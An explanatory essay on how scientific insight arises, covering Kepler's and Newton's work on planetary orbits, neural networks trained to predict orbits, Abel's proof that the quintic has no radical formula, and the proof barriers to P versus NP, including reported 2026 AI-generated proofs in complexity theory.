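Nobody knew the rule behind the planets' motions in advance, whereas the person who sets a parity task knows its hidden rule. Johannes Kepler spent more than twenty years fitting one pattern after another to the motions and ended up with three laws that he could not derive from anything simpler. In 1687 Isaac Newton derived all three from a single law of gravitation. Kepler's trials relied on ideas from the start, so this history does not divide neatly into trial and error followed by insight. In addition, for decades the accuracy of predictions gave astronomers little reason to prefer the theory he built on.

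### Kepler's search for the orbit of Mars

Nicolaus Copernicus had argued in 1543 that the planets circle the Sun. Astronomers knew of six planets, with five gaps between their orbits, and there are exactly five regular solids, including the cube. In 1596 Kepler proposed that one solid fits into each gap, touching the spheres of the planets on either side. He put the cube between Saturn and Jupiter. The sphere around a cube is √3, or about 1.73, times as wide as the sphere inside it, and Saturn is on average about 1.84 times as far from the Sun as Jupiter.

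To test the idea properly, Kepler needed the data of Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman who had recorded planetary positions with the naked eye for decades. The mathematician Terence Tao said in a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Terence Tao*) that the solids missed the data by about 10 per cent and that moving the circles around didn't help.

Kepler's next model, for Mars alone, kept the circle. It placed the Sun off-centre and made Mars move at a steady rate as seen from a second point on the other side of the centre. Finding the best positions for these points took him about 70 rounds of calculation by hand. The model matched the direction of Mars to about 2 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), but it gave the wrong distances. When Kepler moved the circle's centre to halfway between the two points, as the distances required, the directions were off by up to 8 arcminutes,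 about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Older observations were uncertain by about 10 arcminutes, too much to reveal this error, but Brahe's were accurate to one or two, so Kepler gave up the circle.

He then tried an egg-shaped orbit, and at first used an ellipse only because it was easier to calculate with. If half the length of the orbit is taken as 1, this ellipse was narrower than the circle by 0.00858 on each side. The observations required about half of that, 0.00429. In 1605 Kepler realised that a different ellipse, with the Sun at one focus, is narrower by exactly this amount. Its half-width is √(1 − e²), or about 1 − e²/2, where e is the Sun's distance from the centre. For Mars e is 0.0926, so e²/2 is 0.00429.

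Much of this was trial and error, including the 70 rounds and the succession of curves. But Kepler also believed that the Sun moves the planets by a force, so he measured everything from the Sun itself, whereas Copernicus had used the centre of the Earth's orbit. He also saw how to correct the Earth's orbit first. Mars returns to the same point in its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is at a different point in its own, so Kepler could use observations 687 days apart to locate the Earth by triangulation. Without this step, errors in the Earth's position would have distorted every measurement of Mars. Kepler was wrong about the details of the force, which he thought pushed the planets along, but the idea still improved his search.

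Computers can now do the curve fitting by symbolic regression, a direct search for a formula that matches data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2021) searched for a formula giving the distance of Mars from the Sun at each angle, using addition, multiplication, division and the cosine. It found an ellipse with e = 0.093. However, writing the data as distances and angles from the Sun already puts the Sun at the centre, and people chose the cosine because the data repeat. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) therefore treats the Sun's central place and the flatness of the orbit as discoveries separate from the equation. Structure also shortens the search. In one example from *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019), a neural network revealed that two pairs of variables mattered only through their differences, which removed two variables from the problem.

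### What Newton's law added

Kepler's third law, from 1618, states that the square of a planet's period (the time it takes to complete an orbit) is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Mars is on average 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The cube of 1.524 is 3.54, and the square root of 3.54 is 1.88, so the law gives Mars a period of 1.88 years, which matches the observed value.

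Tao notes that Kepler had only six data points for this law, one per planet, and was lucky that they led to the right conclusion. He compares it with a rule promoted by the later astronomer Johann Bode. If the Earth's distance from the Sun is 1, Bode's rule puts the planets from Venus outwards at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on. The rule gave a distance of 2.8, where no planet was known, and put the next planet after Saturn at 19.6. Astronomers then discovered Uranus at 19.2 and the asteroid Ceres at 2.8. But the rule put Neptune at 38.8, and it was found at 30.1, so two successful predictions had not been enough to show that the rule was more than a coincidence. The two cases are not quite equivalent, because Kepler's law fitted its six points much more closely than Bode's rule ever fitted the planets.

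Newton's theory gives a reason for the third law. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius r around the Sun, which has mass M, and takes a time T for each orbit. Its speed is v = 2πr/T. To stay on the circle it must accelerate towards the Sun at v²/r, which is 4π²r/T². According to Newton, gravity supplies an acceleration of GM/r², where G is a constant. Setting the two equal gives

T² = (4π²/GM) r³.

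The planet's mass cancels, so the factor in brackets is the same for every planet. Patel notes that one can also work backwards from the third law and the formula for circular motion to the inverse-square law.

This derivation does better than Kepler's fit on the tests for structural insight. With Jupiter's mass in place of the Sun's, it also applies to Jupiter's moons, so astronomers can use their periods to calculate Jupiter's mass. It also predicts where Kepler's laws fail. The planets pull on each other, so none of them follows an exact ellipse. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier explained Uranus's departures from its calculated path by the pull of an unknown planet. He calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier had started from the distance suggested by Bode's rule, which was much too large, but the disturbances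 of Uranus still led him to the right part of the sky.

### When the better theory scores no better

An astronomer who judged theories only by their accuracy might never have taken this path. Tao goes further than Shimi, saying that Copernicus's theory was at first much less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, which astronomers had been refining for over a thousand years, and became more accurate only with Kepler. The gap may have been smaller, since the historian Owen Gingerich found errors of similar size in sixteenth-century tables based on the two systems. Either way, predicted positions gave astronomers no reason to switch. The new theory's main advantage, which didn't show up in those predictions, was that it fixed the relative sizes of the orbits. Ptolemy's system left these open, and Kepler needed them to find his third law.

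Tao's explanation is that an incomplete version of a correct theory can look worse than a finished version of a wrong one. He adds that progress often depends on dropping an assumption, such as Aristotle's view that objects naturally come to rest, which made a moving Earth seem absurd. He also thinks that nobody can grade a new idea without knowing what later scientists will do with it, so it may never be possible to train a system to recognise fruitful ideas the way one can train it on narrower problems.

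Patel gives trial and error more credit. He compares Kepler to a language model set to produce unusually random output. Kepler tried relationships for twenty years, some musical or astrological, until one matched Brahe's data. Tao agrees that trying many ideas was important, but says that it requires an equal amount of checking, and that checking has become the bottleneck now that AI produces ideas with almost no effort. Patel's comparison fits the third law better than the work on Mars, where Kepler used the size and location of each error to decide what to change next.

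Historians cannot rerun the sixteenth century with a different way of scoring theories, but computer scientists can run a similar experiment with simulated robots. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a robot through a maze, randomly changing the networks and breeding from the ones they selected. One method selected networks whose robots finished closest to the goal. Another ignored the goal and selected for novelty, favoring networks whose robots finished far from where other robots had finished. In the harder maze, heading for the goal led into dead ends because the correct route first turned away from it. Selecting for closeness solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting for novelty solved it in 39. Random selection solved it in 4, so selecting for closeness did no better than chance.

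Novelty search worked because a walled maze has a limited number of places where a robot can finish. Lehman and Stanley also tried a maze with an opening in its outer wall, and novelty search rarely succeeded there because a robot could finish somewhere new just by wandering off. Theories of the planets are more like the open maze, since people can go on inventing new wrong ones forever. The experiment is good evidence that a sensible-looking score can be useless, but it doesn't show that novelty search would have found Newton's law.

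### A network trained on orbits

Training a network to predict orbits tests more directly whether accurate prediction leads to the underlying law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

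Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like gravity by fine-tuning it to predict the force on a planet. If it already worked with forces internally, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it the true forces at 1 per cent of the points on our solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to fit a formula to its predictions.

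Symbolic regression produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where F is the force and m₁ is one of the two masses. Three of the five left out distance. Vafa and colleagues also gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that bases each answer on the two most similar known cases. From that method's answers, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so the formula search did not cause the earlier failures. Unlike the modular addition network, which used one rule for the whole table, this network behaved as if each sample had its own law.

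The difficulty of inferring a planet's mass from its orbit doesn't fully explain the network's failure. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which drops out of its motion. But in the test on our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces on each planet to the same maximum, which removes the mass, and the network still did badly. It also failed after training on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the ratio of those masses.

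In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, the positions of a planet and ten known values of the force, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of their answers were poor too, even though the models had been trained on large amounts of text about physics.

### Changing the test or the network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test is at fault, because fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They left the weights of such a transformer unchanged and fitted a linear probe, a fixed weighted sum of the network's internal values chosen to match the force as closely as possible. On 50 sets of orbits from outside the training range, the probe's correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a probe applied directly to the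 input positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance. However, the formula they extracted from the probe still fell short of Newton's law, because it contained an unexplained remainder in addition to a 1/r² term.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) also warns against reading too much into a successful probe, because a high score is possible even when the quantity accounts for only a small share of what varies inside the network. Vafa and colleagues had avoided probes for the related reason that they can't show which information a network uses. The two findings are compatible, because the network may contain a fair approximation to the force and still not use it when learning a new task.

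In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the network instead. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so nothing in the input showed which intervals were neighbours, as with the numbers in modular addition. The network had only partly learned this in training. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs, so that the network learned to recover from small errors. Given 100 past positions, it predicted well by fitting ellipses. A probe could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well.

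The force appeared clearly only when Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions, which raised the share of the variation in the force that a probe could explain from about 90 to 99.9 per cent. To see why this helps, suppose a planet moves around a circle of radius 1, in units where GM = 1, and the network receives its position every 0.2 units of time. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it carried on in a straight line at the same speed, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). Instead it will be at (0.980, 0.199), because gravity pulls it inwards by 0.040, which is the acceleration of 1 multiplied by 0.2². The straight-line part is easy arithmetic, so the network mainly has to learn the acceleration.

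Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation of motion needs two. If they had chosen by prediction error, they would have picked a longer memory, which gave more accurate predictions. Their result is also limited in scope, since every simulated planet orbited a star of the same mass, and they could find the force with the probe only because they knew what to look for.

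Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the symbols but expressed positions relative to the star. They also added a training signal that linked each body's movement to changes inside the network. After fine-tuning on 25 known forces per orbit, their network scored an average of 0.544 for agreement in direction between predicted and true forces, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.337 for the plain network. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores were 0.413 and 0.271. These figures come from a single pretraining run and fall far short of a force law. In separate forecasts, adding the training signal to the relative coordinates made the predicted positions more accurate on average, but it also made angular momentum, which stays constant on a real orbit, drift more.

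A network with far more physics built in had already yielded a complete formula. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of data on the Sun, the planets and their larger moons. Their network computed a force between each pair of bodies, applied it to both in opposite directions (Newton's third law), and divided the total force on each body by an adjustable mass to get its acceleration (Newton's second law). Gradient descent fitted the masses and the force together. Symbolic regression then tested over 100 million formulas for the force and arrived at Newton's law of gravitation.

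The formula predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from. Using the formula to refit the masses also cut their average error from about 9 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Lemos and colleagues say that they could not have found the formula without the built-in laws, and that no method can discover a theory without some assumptions.

Neither they nor Liu and colleagues built in the inverse square. People supplied the general form of the law, and training or search found how the force depends on distance. Liu and colleagues needed to supply much less, but they also recovered less, because their probe did not produce a formula. The crucial restriction in their experiment made predictions worse, though this may partly reflect the choice of data. Both Liu and colleagues and Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of other planets, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse and fitting ellipses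 was bound to work well. On orbits like that of Uranus, which no single ellipse fits, a network might predict better by learning the force.

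## The quintic equation and P versus NP

Kepler's search for the orbit of Mars could succeed because there was a simple curve to find. For more than 250 years mathematicians looked for a formula that would solve every equation of the fifth degree, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that there isn't one. P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, similarly asks whether there is a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A failed attempt at either problem rules out only that attempt. Proving that no method exists requires an argument that covers every possible method.

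### Formulas up to the fourth degree

The quadratic equation x² + bx + c = 0 has the solutions x = (−b ± √(b² − 4c))/2. In the early sixteenth century Scipione del Ferro and Niccolò Tartaglia each found a method for the cubic. Take x³ + 6x = 20 and write x as u + v. Since (u + v)³ = u³ + v³ + 3uv(u + v), the equation holds if u³ + v³ = 20 and uv = −2. The numbers u³ and v³ then have the sum 20 and the product −8, so they are the solutions of the quadratic t² − 20t − 8 = 0, which are 10 ± √108. This gives

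x = ∛(10 + √108) + ∛(10 − √108) = 2.732 − 0.732 = 2.

Lodovico Ferrari solved the quartic by adding terms that make both sides of the equation perfect squares. Finding those terms requires solving a cubic. Girolamo Cardano published the solutions to both the cubic and the quartic in 1545.

These formulas use the equation's coefficients, the four arithmetic operations, and radicals (square roots, cube roots and so on), which are sometimes nested. The cubic reduces to a quadratic and the quartic to a cubic, so people expected the quintic to reduce to a quartic. In 1683 Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus proposed a substitution that was supposed to remove the middle terms of any equation. For the quintic, this substitution requires solving an equation of degree 24. Leonhard Euler and Étienne Bézout tried other approaches in the 1760s but did not find a formula either.

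### Lagrange's question

In 1770–71, Joseph-Louis Lagrange instead asked why the earlier tricks had worked. He found that each one calculates an intermediate quantity built from the equation's unknown roots (its solutions). Whether a trick works depends on how many different values this quantity takes when the roots change places.

The coefficients don't depend on the order of the roots. In the quadratic above, for example, −b is the sum of the two roots and c is their product. Any expression that stays the same however the roots are reordered can be calculated from the coefficients without radicals. If reordering the roots gives an expression k different values, those values are the solutions of an equation of degree k whose coefficients can be calculated in the same way.

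For the cubic, Lagrange's quantity is t = x₁ + ωx₂ + ω²x₃, where ω is a complex number whose cube is 1. It takes six values, one for each order of the three roots. Moving every root along by one place multiplies t by ω or ω², which leaves t³ unchanged. So t³ takes only two values, which can be found by solving a quadratic. For x³ + 6x = 20, these values are 27(10 ± √108), which are 27 times the numbers under the cube roots in the formula above.

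For the quartic, the expression x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ takes only three values under the 24 possible orders of the roots, so solving a cubic is enough. Five roots have 120 orders, and the fifth power of the corresponding t takes 24 values, which leads to an equation of degree 24, as in Tschirnhaus's failed attempt. Further work reduces the degree to six, which is still higher than that of the original equation. Lagrange doubted that the approach could succeed, but he had not shown that no better expression exists.

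Paolo Ruffini, an Italian doctor and mathematician, published a long argument in 1799 that no formula for the quintic exists. Building on Lagrange, he proved that no expression in five independent roots takes exactly three or four values, which rules out reducing the quintic to a cubic or a quartic. But he assumed without proof that every radical in a formula is an expression in the roots. Few mathematicians accepted the argument.

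Abel supplied the missing step in a six-page pamphlet. Three years earlier, while still at school in Norway, he thought he had found a formula. The Danish mathematician Ferdinand Degen asked him for a numerical example, and Abel discovered his mistake. Around 1830, Évariste Galois found a criterion for whether a particular equation can be solved by radicals. For instance, x⁵ = 2 can be, but x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 cannot.

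### How permuting the roots defeats nested radicals

Abel and Galois used algebra, but a version of the proof that Vladimir Arnold taught to Moscow school pupils in the 1960s uses moving points and is easier to follow. Arnold treated the five roots as points in the complex plane and slid them around until they had changed places. The coefficients change along the way but return to their starting values, because they don't depend on the order of the roots.

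Suppose a formula calculates x₁ from the coefficients. As the roots slide, the formula's value must follow x₁. If the formula uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, its value returns to where it started when the coefficients do. But the slide has moved x₁ to where another root started, so the formula no longer gives x₁.

Radicals allow a formula to end at a different value even when the coefficients return to their starting values. For example, if a number D starts at 1 and travels once around zero back to 1, its square root starts at 1, passes through i and ends at −1.

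Two slides, A and B, can rule out a formula with a single layer of radicals. We carry out A, then B, then A backwards, then B backwards. Running A backwards undoes any turns around zero that a number under a radical made during A, and the same is true of B, so every radical in the first layer ends where it started. The roots may not, because the order of the slides matters. Suppose A moves the roots in places 1, 2 and 3 around a cycle, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, and B does the same with places 3, 4 and 5. A root that starts in place 2 goes to 3 under A and then to 4 under B. Running A backwards leaves it there, and running B backwards takes it to 3. By the same steps, the roots in places 1 and 4 return, while the other three move around a cycle from 2 to 3 to 5 and back to 2. No formula with one layer of radicals works, because its radicals all return to their starting values while three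 of the roots change places.

This also deals with radicals inside radicals. The combined slide again moves three roots around a cycle, just as A and B did. One can therefore build A and B themselves out of such four-part slides. Each of them then brings the inner radicals back to their starting values, and the same cancelling brings back the next layer. The construction can be repeated for as many layers as the formula has, and three roots still end up out of place. (The slides also have to avoid making any number under a radical zero, which is always possible.)

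Five roots are needed because A and B each move three roots and share exactly one. With only three roots, a four-part slide can still move all three around a cycle, but combining two such slides in the same four-part pattern brings every root back. Two layers of radicals are then enough, matching the square root inside a cube root in the cubic formula. With four roots, three layers are enough.

This argument passes all three tests for structural insight. It applies to formulas that nobody has written down, it extends to every degree above five, and it explains why attempts succeeded at lower degrees but failed at five.

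The theorem concerns only radicals. The equation x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 has a solution near 1.167304, which Newton's method finds by repeatedly using the error and slope at a guess to correct it. Starting from 1.2, three corrections give the solution to six decimal places. The method easily finds a number that no formula with radicals can express, because it searches among numbers instead of formulas.

### What the failed attempts contributed

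The failed attempts by Tschirnhaus, Euler and Bézout helped because they left details for Lagrange to explain. The failures alone didn't rule out success on the next try. Knowing that a method ended in an equation of degree 24 was much more informative, because mathematicians could compare that number with the smaller ones the method gave for equations of lower degree. Ruffini's incomplete proof and Abel's false formula are also good examples of the productive mistakes that Shimi defends.

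But Lagrange relied on the methods that had worked for lower-degree equations at least as much as on the failed attempts at the quintic, and none of those attempts contained the proof that no general formula exists. Shimi remarked in the discussion under Ngo's post that insights often redefine the rules of the game. For the quintic, mathematicians stopped looking for a formula that works and began asking how any such formula must behave when the roots are swapped. It is impossible to know whether Lagrange would have asked this without the earlier failures.

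A search through formulas for the quintic could have gone on forever without showing that none would work. Trial and error can still settle a problem like this, but the trials have to be attempts at a proof. Abel's impossibility proof is a finite text that a reader can check, so a search through proofs could have found it. For P versus NP, researchers have proved three theorems about which kinds of proof cannot succeed.

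### What P versus NP asks

In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the data could confirm the length by adding up the distances. By June 2003 researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, but they did not prove that none was shorter than Helsgaun's until May 2004. The full proof took the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. Researchers had to exclude large groups of routes together, because the number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits.

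P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, the question "Is there a round trip of at most 860,000 units?" is in NP because the trip itself is the proof. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

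The route problem is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for all maps would provide one for every problem in NP. Solving one enormous map, as the Swedish project did, does not provide such an algorithm. To prove P ≠ NP, somebody would have to show that every polynomial-time algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, fails on some map.

Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. Decades of failure to find a fast algorithm are part of the reason, but such failures can mislead. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that this problem is in NP, but no one proved that it is also in P until three computer scientists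 in Kanpur did so in 2002.

### Relativization

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay examined what happens if every algorithm can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of one particular kind in a single step. In many complexity theory proofs, researchers run algorithms and compare their outputs, without examining how they work, to construct a problem on which every fast algorithm gives at least one wrong answer. Such a proof relativizes, meaning it remains valid if all the algorithms can consult the same oracle.

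Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. The first is powerful enough to make finding a solution no harder than checking one. The second may hide a single password among all the strings of n bits, and answers only whether a given string is the password. Checking a proposed password takes one question, but deciding whether a password exists can take 2ⁿ questions, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 50, because a wrong guess rules out only itself. A proof that works with every oracle would have to reach the same conclusion for both, so no such proof can settle P versus NP.

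For the password oracle, blind search is provably the best anyone can do. Real problems, such as finding routes on a map, have visible structure, and the difficulty is to show that no algorithm can exploit it well enough. A proof therefore has to use something about how computations work inside. *The QMA Singularity*, a post by Aaronson about a related question in quantum computing, calls the need for such non-relativizing techniques "not at all an insuperable barrier".

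### Natural proofs

Circuits let researchers examine the individual steps of a computation. A circuit is a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT operations that turns n input bits into one output bit. Any problem in P has circuits whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Showing that some problem in NP needs larger circuits would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all functions need enormous circuits, because there are far more functions than small circuits. A function of 20 bits, for example, is a table of 1,048,576 outputs, each 0 or 1, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ such functions. It is harder to prove that a particular function in NP needs large circuits.

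In the 1980s researchers proved that shallow circuits, which have a fixed number of layers, must be extremely large to compute parity. In any small shallow circuit, one can fix some of the inputs so that the output stays constant even though many inputs are still free. Parity cannot be made constant this way, because flipping any free bit changes the answer. The proof thus uses a property that parity has and that every function with small shallow circuits lacks.

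In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that a randomly chosen table of outputs usually has this property, and that a computer can test a table for it efficiently, in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the table's size. They called a proof natural if it depends on a property with both features, and showed that the known proofs about such restricted circuits were natural or could easily be made so.

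Their theorem involves pseudorandom functions, which are important in cryptography. Such a function has a small circuit with a secret key built into it, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. If someone had a natural property that worked against all small circuits instead of only shallow ones, they could test a table of outputs for that property. A table from a pseudorandom function would always fail the test, because the function has a small circuit, but a truly random table would often pass. The test could therefore tell a pseudorandom function from a random one, which is supposed to be infeasible.

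The test may take a long time because it has to read the whole table, but the key can be made long enough to allow for this. With 20 input bits, a test whose running time is the square of the table size needs about 10¹² steps, while a 400-bit key has about 10¹²⁰ possible values. A pseudorandom function is "strong" if telling it from a random one takes at least about 2 to the power kᵋ steps, where k is the key length and ε is some fixed number above 0. If k is a high enough power of the number of input bits, this number of steps exceeds any fixed power of the table size.

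If strong pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that a function needs more than polynomial-size circuits. Most cryptographers believe they do exist, and their existence would follow, for example, if factoring large numbers is sufficiently hard. A natural proof of P ≠ NP would be self-defeating, because the property it used to show that one problem is hard would also give a fast way to break codes that depend on hard problems.

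The theorem rules out a useful kind of feedback. A program searching for hard functions could score them by how complicated their tables are. The score would have to be high for a good share of all functions, low for every function with a small circuit, and quick to calculate from the table. Under the assumption about pseudorandom functions, no such score exists. Large parities give no partial credit either, but elimination solves them, whereas a pseudorandom function is designed to have no such shortcut. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes a subfield called meta-complexity, which studies how the difficulty of proving hardness depends on the difficulty of spotting hidden patterns in data that look random.

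A proof can avoid the barrier by using a property that very few functions have, such as an unusual symmetry of one particular function, or a property that is very slow to test. Aaronson points out in the comments under *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* that switching to stronger axioms is not enough by itself, because it may still be possible to extract an efficient test from the proof. In 2011 Ryan Williams proved a limit on what small circuits of another restricted kind can do, and his proof got past all the known barriers. He derived the limit from an algorithm that is slightly faster than trying every possibility.

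The theorem limits proof methods, whether people or machines use them. A program can still generate proofs and have Lean check them, because checking a proof doesn't require a test for whether a function is hard. The theorem also helps such a program by showing which proofs are not worth trying. But a solver trained mainly on existing circuit proofs might tend toward natural proofs.

### Algebrization

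Around 1990 researchers found a way to get past relativization by replacing logical formulas with polynomials. For inputs of 0 and 1, "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The polynomials also have values at numbers where the original formula has no meaning, such as x = 2, and these extra values make it possible to catch errors in long computations. The most famous result is IP = PSPACE, which means that a checker who can ask random questions can verify the answer to any problem solvable with a modest amount of memory, even if the answers come from a powerful but untrustworthy source. Aaronson, in *Papers and Surveys*, notes that Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had found an oracle for which even a weaker version of the result fails, so its proof cannot relativize.

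Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that this technique isn't enough for P versus NP either. They gave algorithms access to an oracle extended to a polynomial. The main results proved by the technique still held, but P ≠ NP was true for some of these oracles and false for others. A proof of P ≠ NP therefore needs a step that fails when algorithms have access to these extended oracles.

### Aaronson's signs of a wrong proof

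On 6 August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar, a mathematician at HP Labs, sent other researchers a 103-page claimed proof of P ≠ NP (MIT News, *3 questions*). Aaronson bet $200,000 that it was wrong before he could point to a specific error, and within days other researchers found fatal flaws. He then explained his confidence in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*.

Aaronson's most important sign that a proof is wrong, which Ngo also cites, is that the author can't immediately explain why it fails for similar problems that are in P. The standard hard problem is 3SAT, which asks whether a list of conditions, each on three yes-or-no variables, can all be satisfied at once. If each condition contains only two variables, the problem is called 2SAT and has a fast algorithm. XOR-SAT, where each condition fixes the parity of some variables, can also be solved quickly, by Gaussian elimination. An argument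 that there are 2ⁿ combinations and that each one takes time to exclude would also "prove" that 2SAT is hard. Aaronson was fairly sure that this test had refuted every attempt he had seen. A reviewer in the comments under his earlier list recalled one author who replied that his key lemma was false for 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast algorithm, which was the difference from 3SAT that he needed to explain.

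Three other signs also concern the mathematics:

- The proof takes no account of the known techniques for designing fast algorithms, such as linear programming.
- It doesn't establish any weaker results on the way, although P ≠ NP seemed to be dozens of steps beyond anything known.
- It doesn't include the known results about restricted circuits as special cases.

The remaining signs are more about presentation and style. The paper isn't divided into lemmas, theorems and proofs, and it lacks a clear overview of how it overcomes the barriers. It depends on subtle points of descriptive complexity, a field that classifies problems by the logic needed to state them. Its author already discusses the philosophical meaning of the achievement in the first draft.

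Deolalikar's paper failed for several reasons. Neil Immerman found critical errors in its use of descriptive complexity. The paper also tried to show hardness from the way the solutions of random problems are arranged, but Williams objected that this arrangement can't separate hard problems from much easier ones.

Aaronson had already published ten similar signs for judging claimed mathematical breakthroughs in general in January 2008. He warned that a paper can fail some of the tests and be right, or pass all of them and be wrong. One commenter thought the 2002 primality proof failed three of them. Aaronson disagreed because he saw a substantial new idea in the proof and good use of recent work. An outsider would have struggled to settle that disagreement without understanding the proof, so some of the signs require more judgment than they appear to.

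AI has since made the signs about presentation less reliable. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper almost unreadable and complained that it didn't explain how it could use earlier work despite known impossibility results. In 2010 that would have been a strong reason to stop reading, but this proof came with a Lean certificate, and Aaronson was fairly sure that it was correct. The 2SAT test is unaffected because it follows from the mathematics. A correct proof of P ≠ NP must break down for 2SAT at some step, whether or not anyone can find that step.

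### The problem as of December 2026

At the start of December 2026, Eurasia Review reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed P versus NP as unsolved. But by then AI systems had produced several claims about closely related problems.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found the proof on 16 October and OpenAI checked it with Lean the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic also announced a refutation. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan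 Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, agreed to organise an independent review with Williams, but stressed that their involvement did not certify the result.

This would not show that P = NP, because a method can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial. For example, 2 to the power √n is about 10³⁰ when n is 10,000, while n³ is 10¹². It also would not necessarily weaken the natural proofs barrier, which only requires pseudorandom functions that withstand attacks of length 2 to the power kᵋ for some ε, however small.

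If the refutation holds up, it illustrates how little failed attempts prove. Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis, largely because nobody had found a faster algorithm in about 25 years. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Williams had long been sceptical of the hypothesis and felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the reasoning behind the proof.

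On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. The conjecture states that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. Elimination calculates the determinant of an n by n table in about n³ steps, but the best known circuits for the permanent have a size of about 2ⁿ.

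The new lower bounds are far from 2ⁿ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) gives Anthropic's bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) and OpenAI's weaker bound as exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). Anthropic's bound is n raised to the power c(log n)^(1/3), where c is a positive constant. The factor (log n)^(1/3) grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but the factor is only 2.4 when n is a million and 3.0 when n is a trillion.

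Both companies also published Lean versions. Three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's version, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), but there was no public record of a full review by human experts. In RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Varun Kanade of Oxford said the results may bring researchers closer to solving P versus NP, though solving it will probably need new approaches.

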